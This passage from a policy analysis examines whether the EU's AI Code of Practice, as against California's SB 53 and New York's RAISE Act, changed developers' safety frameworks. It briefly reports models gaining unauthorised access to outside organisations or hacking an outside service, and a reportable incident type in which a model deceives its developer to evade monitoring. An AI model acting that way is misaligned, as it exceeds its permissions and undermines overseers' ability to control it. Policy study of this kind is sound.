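Meta has applied the new policy at least once. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concludes that the model had probably reached the high level for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and Meta released the model after adding them. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that tests also showed the model had too little autonomous ability to pose a loss-of-control risk. These disclosures are comparable to those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, and Meta's promise to publish such reports is firmer than the Code's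 conditional duty to do so.

### Complying without a signature

Non-signatories have to justify their own measures to the AI Office, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. Meta would have to do this for all three chapters, and xAI for transparency and copyright. On manipulation, for example, Meta would have to cite work outside its framework or argue that its models pose no systemic risk of this kind.

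The European Commission justifies sending non-signatories more requests by saying that the Office knows less about how they comply, including how they change their models over time. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the Office applies that standard strictly, a company gains little freedom by not signing, because it does similar work and must also explain each difference from the Code.

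So far the Office's public actions do not show that it treats non-signatories more harshly. It has not named the companies that received its first formal requests in August 2026, and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them. The October requests about incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. Bot Mutiny relays that Anthropic's case involved a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Next Web reported a similar incident at Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing, but coverage of the October requests mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic.

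xAI's best-known trouble with the Commission falls under a different law. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X had its Grok chatbot undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission's investigation runs under the Digital Services Act, so neither xAI's signature on the safety chapter nor its refusal of the other two decides the outcome.

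Training-data summaries allow a more direct check, because the Act requires them from signatories and non-signatories alike. Signing turns out to be a poor guide to who publishes them:

- Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories for releasing new models without adequate summaries.
- In April 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found none that met the official template from OpenAI, Google or xAI.
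- By the middle of the year, Maynard, who maintains a dataset of the summaries, had found one for Meta's Muse Spark but none on the template from Anthropic or Mistral.
- xAI later published one for Grok 4.5. According to Maynard, it stated there that it had not signed the Code, which is true only of two chapters, and that it honours opt-outs from training directly.

When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 training-data summaries and, by its assessment, another 20 models should have had one. Signatories were evidently reluctant to disclose their training data too. That supports xAI's claim that this was a burdensome part of the EU's rules, though much of the burden comes from the Act rather than the Code.

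### Why most other developers signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the whole Code, and several of them had models much like Meta's. If the safety chapter had been unworkable or prohibitively expensive, at least one of them would probably have refused to sign, as Meta did, or signed only the other two chapters.

But these companies faced rules whether or not they signed the Code, so a company could sign a text it considered burdensome if the alternative looked worse. The AI Office offered signatories simpler compliance, more predictable enforcement and less administrative work (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*). Google agreed to sign while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

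As an invented example, suppose a developer spends €5 million a year on the relevant safety work, and expects to spend €20 million under the Code or €25 million if it complies with the Act another way. It signs, even though the Code quadruples its costs. A second developer already spends €18 million, and expects to spend €20 million under the Code or €19 million on its own route. It refuses, even though the Code would have added little to what it does. Both developers choose the cheaper route, regardless of how far the Code goes beyond their existing practice.

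The same reasoning applies to staying in the Code. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but all six companies were still on the European Commission's list in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. By then they had more than a year's experience of the Code's requirements and apparently still preferred the Code to the alternative, although leaving just as enforcement began would also have drawn the AI Office's attention.

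## Whether the Code or something else caused the changes

A company that changed its safety practices after July 2025 may have had reasons other than the Code. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, which both regulate the most advanced models. Companies had also made promises at the Seoul summit, their models were becoming more dangerous, and their own researchers were studying new risks. The AI Act would have applied to them even without the Code.

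Each of these causes would produce different evidence. If SB 53 caused a change, companies subject to it should have made the change whether or not they signed the Code. If the Code caused it, signatories should have made the change and Meta, which did not sign, should not have. If a company was reacting to what a model could do, it should usually be able to name the ability that worried it.

### What the two American laws require

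Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Code came out, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reported. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with about 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, according to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. The strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

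- publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and risks from internal use;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part;
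- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe its approach and then follow it. It does not forbid releasing a model whose risks the company considers unacceptable. California State Assembly staff called this "a very light-touch approach" in their analysis of the bill.

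The law also covers a narrower set of risks than the Code. A risk is "catastrophic" only if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with CBRN weapons, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A cyberattack that a human hacker directs with a model's help seems to fall outside this definition but clearly falls under the Code.

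New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it on 19 December and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final law requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report incidents, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so before then companies could only have acted in anticipation of it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law closely tracks SB 53, so it probably gave companies subject to SB 53 few new reasons to change anything by December 2026.

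### Which duties come only from the Code

METR's example framework is a convenient way to compare the Code with SB 53. METR wrote the August 2025 version to match the final Code, before SB 53 became law. In the 26 November version, METR added California's requirements and coloured each passage to show whether it comes from the Code or the AI Act, from SB 53, or from neither.

The last group includes best practices and suggested methods. It also includes passages on Model Reports, responsibilities, incident reports and transparency. The Code requires these four things, but a company does not have to write them into its Framework.

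Comparing the two versions shows roughly what SB 53 adds for a company that already follows the Code. The largest addition is a section on quarterly reports about the risks of internal use. METR also replaced published summaries with a promise to publish the framework and model reports themselves, apart from redactions. It added monthly updates for whistleblowers on how the company is handling their concerns. It also added a type of reportable incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this.

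METR's marks and the text of SB 53 also show what the Code adds for a company that already follows SB 53. Only the Code requires it to:

- assess harmful manipulation;
- estimate the probability and severity of each risk, and apply a safety margin;
- forecast when its models will pass their highest risk tier so far;
- refrain from going ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable;
- have independent evaluators test its models by default, where SB 53 only requires it to describe how it uses third parties;
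- name the attackers its security should stop;
- separate ownership, monitoring, assurance and oversight of risk, or justify another arrangement;
- send a regulator its unredacted Framework and a detailed Model Report.

The two laws overlap on capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of weights, yearly reviews and incident reporting. METR warns that its example may not fully comply with either law, so the marks are a guide rather than a legal opinion, but they are still useful for identifying which changes could be due to the Code alone.

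### The main changes and their possible causes

The table lists the main public changes and one new reporting duty. In the last column, "no" means SB 53 does not require the change. The RAISE Act was not yet in force for any of them.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Does a US state law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2025 | Signatories owe the AI Office a Model Report on each new systemic-risk model | The Code | No, though SB 53 requires a shorter public report |
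| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold | Its own research, work with outside experts and evolving best practice | No |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" | Yes |
| February 2026 | Microsoft adds loss of control and manipulation | The Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act together | Loss of control yes, manipulation no |
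| By March 2026 | Anthropic's compliance framework covers manipulation | None specific to manipulation | No |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability | No |
| April 2026 | Google adds lower capability thresholds | To notice less extreme risks sooner | Partly: SB 53 requires thresholds for harms of a similar scale |
| April 2026 | Meta adds loss of control and promises a report on each frontier release | Its framework names neither the Code nor SB 53 | Yes, in substance |
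| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework, which includes manipulation | SB 53 and the Code | The framework yes, manipulation no |
| June 2026 | xAI names all four of the Code's compulsory risks | Footnotes citing the Code | Three of the four, at least in part |

The reasons companies give for a change are useful evidence but don't settle what caused it. A company may prefer to credit its own research over a regulator, and its lawyers may list every law that could apply. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, so it had a reason to emphasise that law when it announced its framework. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out plans for complying with the law.

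More dangerous models best explain the one major release restriction in the table. Anthropic could point to specific things Mythos Preview had done. Concerns about a model's abilities had also led Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, before the Code came out. Laws better explain the new documents and categories, which often appeared close to a legal deadline and without reference to a test result.

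The cause of Mistral's staged release of Large 4 is less clear. The release fits the Code, and SB 53 probably did not apply. But even without the Code, Mistral had reasons to involve security companies early, because the model was able to hack and Mistral hoped to sell to them.

### Why companies added manipulation

Manipulation is the best test of the Code's influence because SB 53 gives companies almost no reason to track it. An influence campaign fits none of the three kinds of behaviour in the law's definition. The closest match is theft "by false pretense", which could cover a model that defrauded people on its own, but only if the fraud caused more than $1 billion in damage or led to mass casualties. Article 55 of the AI Act does not list manipulation either, since it refers to systemic risks only in general terms.

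The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, three months before the final Code. In May 2026 it brought persuasion back, but only in the document it wrote for regulators, and it still preferred monitoring to pre-release testing. OpenAI's legal duties had changed a lot by then, while its view of the risk seems to have changed little. Of the two texts OpenAI names, only the Code requires this category.

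Other explanations fit OpenAI's case poorly. If OpenAI had become more worried about how persuasive its models were, it would probably have restored the persuasion category in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own approach to severe risks. The Seoul commitments cannot explain the timing, because OpenAI had already made them when it dropped the category.

Anthropic similarly covered manipulation in its compliance framework but not in its voluntary policy. xAI cites the Code directly. Microsoft said three legal texts prompted its update, but of these only the Code clearly requires a manipulation category.

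Google is the exception. Flynn and colleagues credit Google's own research for the new threshold. This is credible because Google published an actual threshold and soon tested a model against it, while OpenAI and Microsoft published little more than the category. But the research better explains how Google was able to write a threshold than why it added one ten weeks after the Code came out. Google may already have had the work under way and finished it sooner because of the Code, or it might have done the same without any law.

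Meta is subject to the AI Act but did not sign the Code, and its framework still has no manipulation category. This suggests that the Act alone would not have led every company to add one, at least not by now. The AI Office could have asked for the category later, but it would first have had to establish that Article 55 covers manipulation, a point that companies accepted by signing the Code.

The Code therefore probably caused at least OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI to list manipulation as a risk, and very likely Anthropic too. There is little public evidence on how much it changed testing at most of these companies.

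### Why companies published frameworks

Developers published safety frameworks for several reasons, and the Code was not the strongest. The Seoul commitments came before it. METR's December 2025 list of companies with published policies includes Meta, NVIDIA, Magic and G42, none of which has signed the Code. SB 53 then required the largest developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code requires them to publish only a summary, and only where necessary.

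The dates mostly suggest that California's SB 53, rather than the Code, prompted the changes. Anthropic and xAI both published new frameworks in the two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and both named the law. The timing of OpenAI's document fits the start of EU fines somewhat better than the start of SB 53. OpenAI may have relied on its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53 until then.

SB 53 is enough to explain why OpenAI has a public framework. The Code had more influence on what the framework looks like. It explains the manipulation heading and the passage on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although the definition of severe harm comes partly from SB 53. Asking which one "caused" the document is therefore a little misleading.

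Using one document for both laws may also make some of the Code's requirements enforceable in California, an effect neither law would have alone. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework and forbids materially false statements about its compliance. OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. SB 53 does not require that promise, but if OpenAI broke it in a case involving a catastrophic risk, California could have grounds to act.

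### Signatories and non-signatories

The comparison becomes clearer when companies are grouped by which rules apply to them.

| | Signed the safety chapter | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probably subject to SB 53 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI: public framework that lists manipulation | Meta: public framework without manipulation |
| Probably not subject to SB 53, or unclear | Mistral: no public framework by June 2026 | DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud: no public framework by December 2025 |

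Companies in the top row have public frameworks whether or not they signed the Code, and those in the bottom row have none. One would expect this if SB 53 and earlier voluntary promises mattered more for publication than the Code did. In the top row, the signatories' frameworks cover manipulation and Meta's does not, as one would expect if the Code led the signatories to add it.

Meta also made several of the same changes as signatories. It added loss of control as a risk two months after Microsoft did, promised a public report on each frontier release, and named the executives responsible for decisions. SB 53 covers models that evade control and requires public reports and a description of internal governance. The Code is therefore a weak explanation for why signatories made these changes, though it may have influenced the details.

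The three Chinese developers add less to the comparison. None had published a framework, so they had not made the same changes as signatories. But they also differ from the American companies in their home regulators, their markets and their distance from the frontier, any of which could explain the gap.

Meta is not a clean control group because it is a single company and it chose not to sign. A company that does not want to assess manipulation is more likely to refuse a Code that requires it, so Meta might have left the category out whatever the Code contained. Mistral is also only one company, and it may not have had a systemic-risk model until October 2026.

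The Code has probably influenced Meta as well. Meta must justify its own measures to the AI Office, and its framework contains a rule on reviews that closely resembles the Code's. Meta could have taken that rule from the Code or from METR's example, which anyone may copy and which contains nearly the same rule. Either way, the wording originated in the Code. If non-signatories adopt parts of the Code, comparing them with signatories will understate the Code's effect.

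### Whether the Code shaped the American laws

SB 53 would not be a fully independent cause if California had copied it from the Code. The timing makes some influence possible. California's expert working group published its final report in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to include the report's ideas, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported. The Code also came out that July, after several public drafts.

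The documentary evidence suggests that SB 53 had sources other than the Code. The legislature's findings in AGORA's copy of the bill mention the working group and frameworks that major developers had "already voluntarily established", but not the EU. Assembly staff likewise described the bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. California had also tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed before the Code had a first draft.

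The differences between the texts are further evidence against copying. SB 53 uses a higher computing threshold, omits manipulation, and adds quarterly reports on internal use that the Code does not require. It lets California accept compliance with certain federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, but has no similar provision for EU rules.

The Code could still affect the documents companies write to comply with SB 53, which is different from influencing the law itself. The law requires companies to describe how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices, and METR's example does this partly by citing the Code.

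Amendments to New York's law brought it closer to California's law, not the EU's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, and the amendments aligned it with California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions. The legislature had passed the original bill a month before the final Code was published.

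A shared origin is the more likely explanation for the overlap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones, which mirror industry practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation draws on companies' frameworks. If European and Californian drafters both borrowed from the same companies, their texts would be similar even if neither copied the other. This also makes it harder to credit the Code for the measures that both texts contain.

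### Whether policies would have loosened without the Code

Even where the Code added nothing new, it could matter by keeping companies from dropping existing practices. It did not keep them from loosening their voluntary policies. Anthropic gave up its central promise about unsafe models in February 2026, seven months after announcing it would sign. Meta, which had not signed, softened its rules two months later. xAI dropped its two numerical limits in June 2026, in a document that cites the Code.

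There is better evidence that the Code preserved a minimum standard in companies' legal documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework omits the competitor exception found in its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 would have allowed the exception if OpenAI published and followed it. The Code is the more likely reason for the omission, because it bars signatories from going ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, whatever their competitors do. However, the Frontier Governance Framework is only a summary, and OpenAI still decides which risks are acceptable.

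As Anthropic argued, SB 53 keeps companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", but a company can still abandon them if it publishes the change and a justification. The Code also lets a company revise its Framework, but the revised version must contain everything the Code requires.

Legal duties may also have made it easier for companies to loosen their voluntary policies, because a regulator now required a minimum anyway. No company has given this as a reason. Anthropic attributed its change to competition, and OpenAI adopted its competitor exception in April 2025, before the Code was final and before SB 53 became law. Competition therefore created at least some of the pressure to loosen, and that pressure would have existed without the Code. Whether companies would have loosened their policies further without the Code is unknown, because every leading Western developer has been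 subject to the AI Act since August 2025, and most have also been subject to SB 53 since January 2026.
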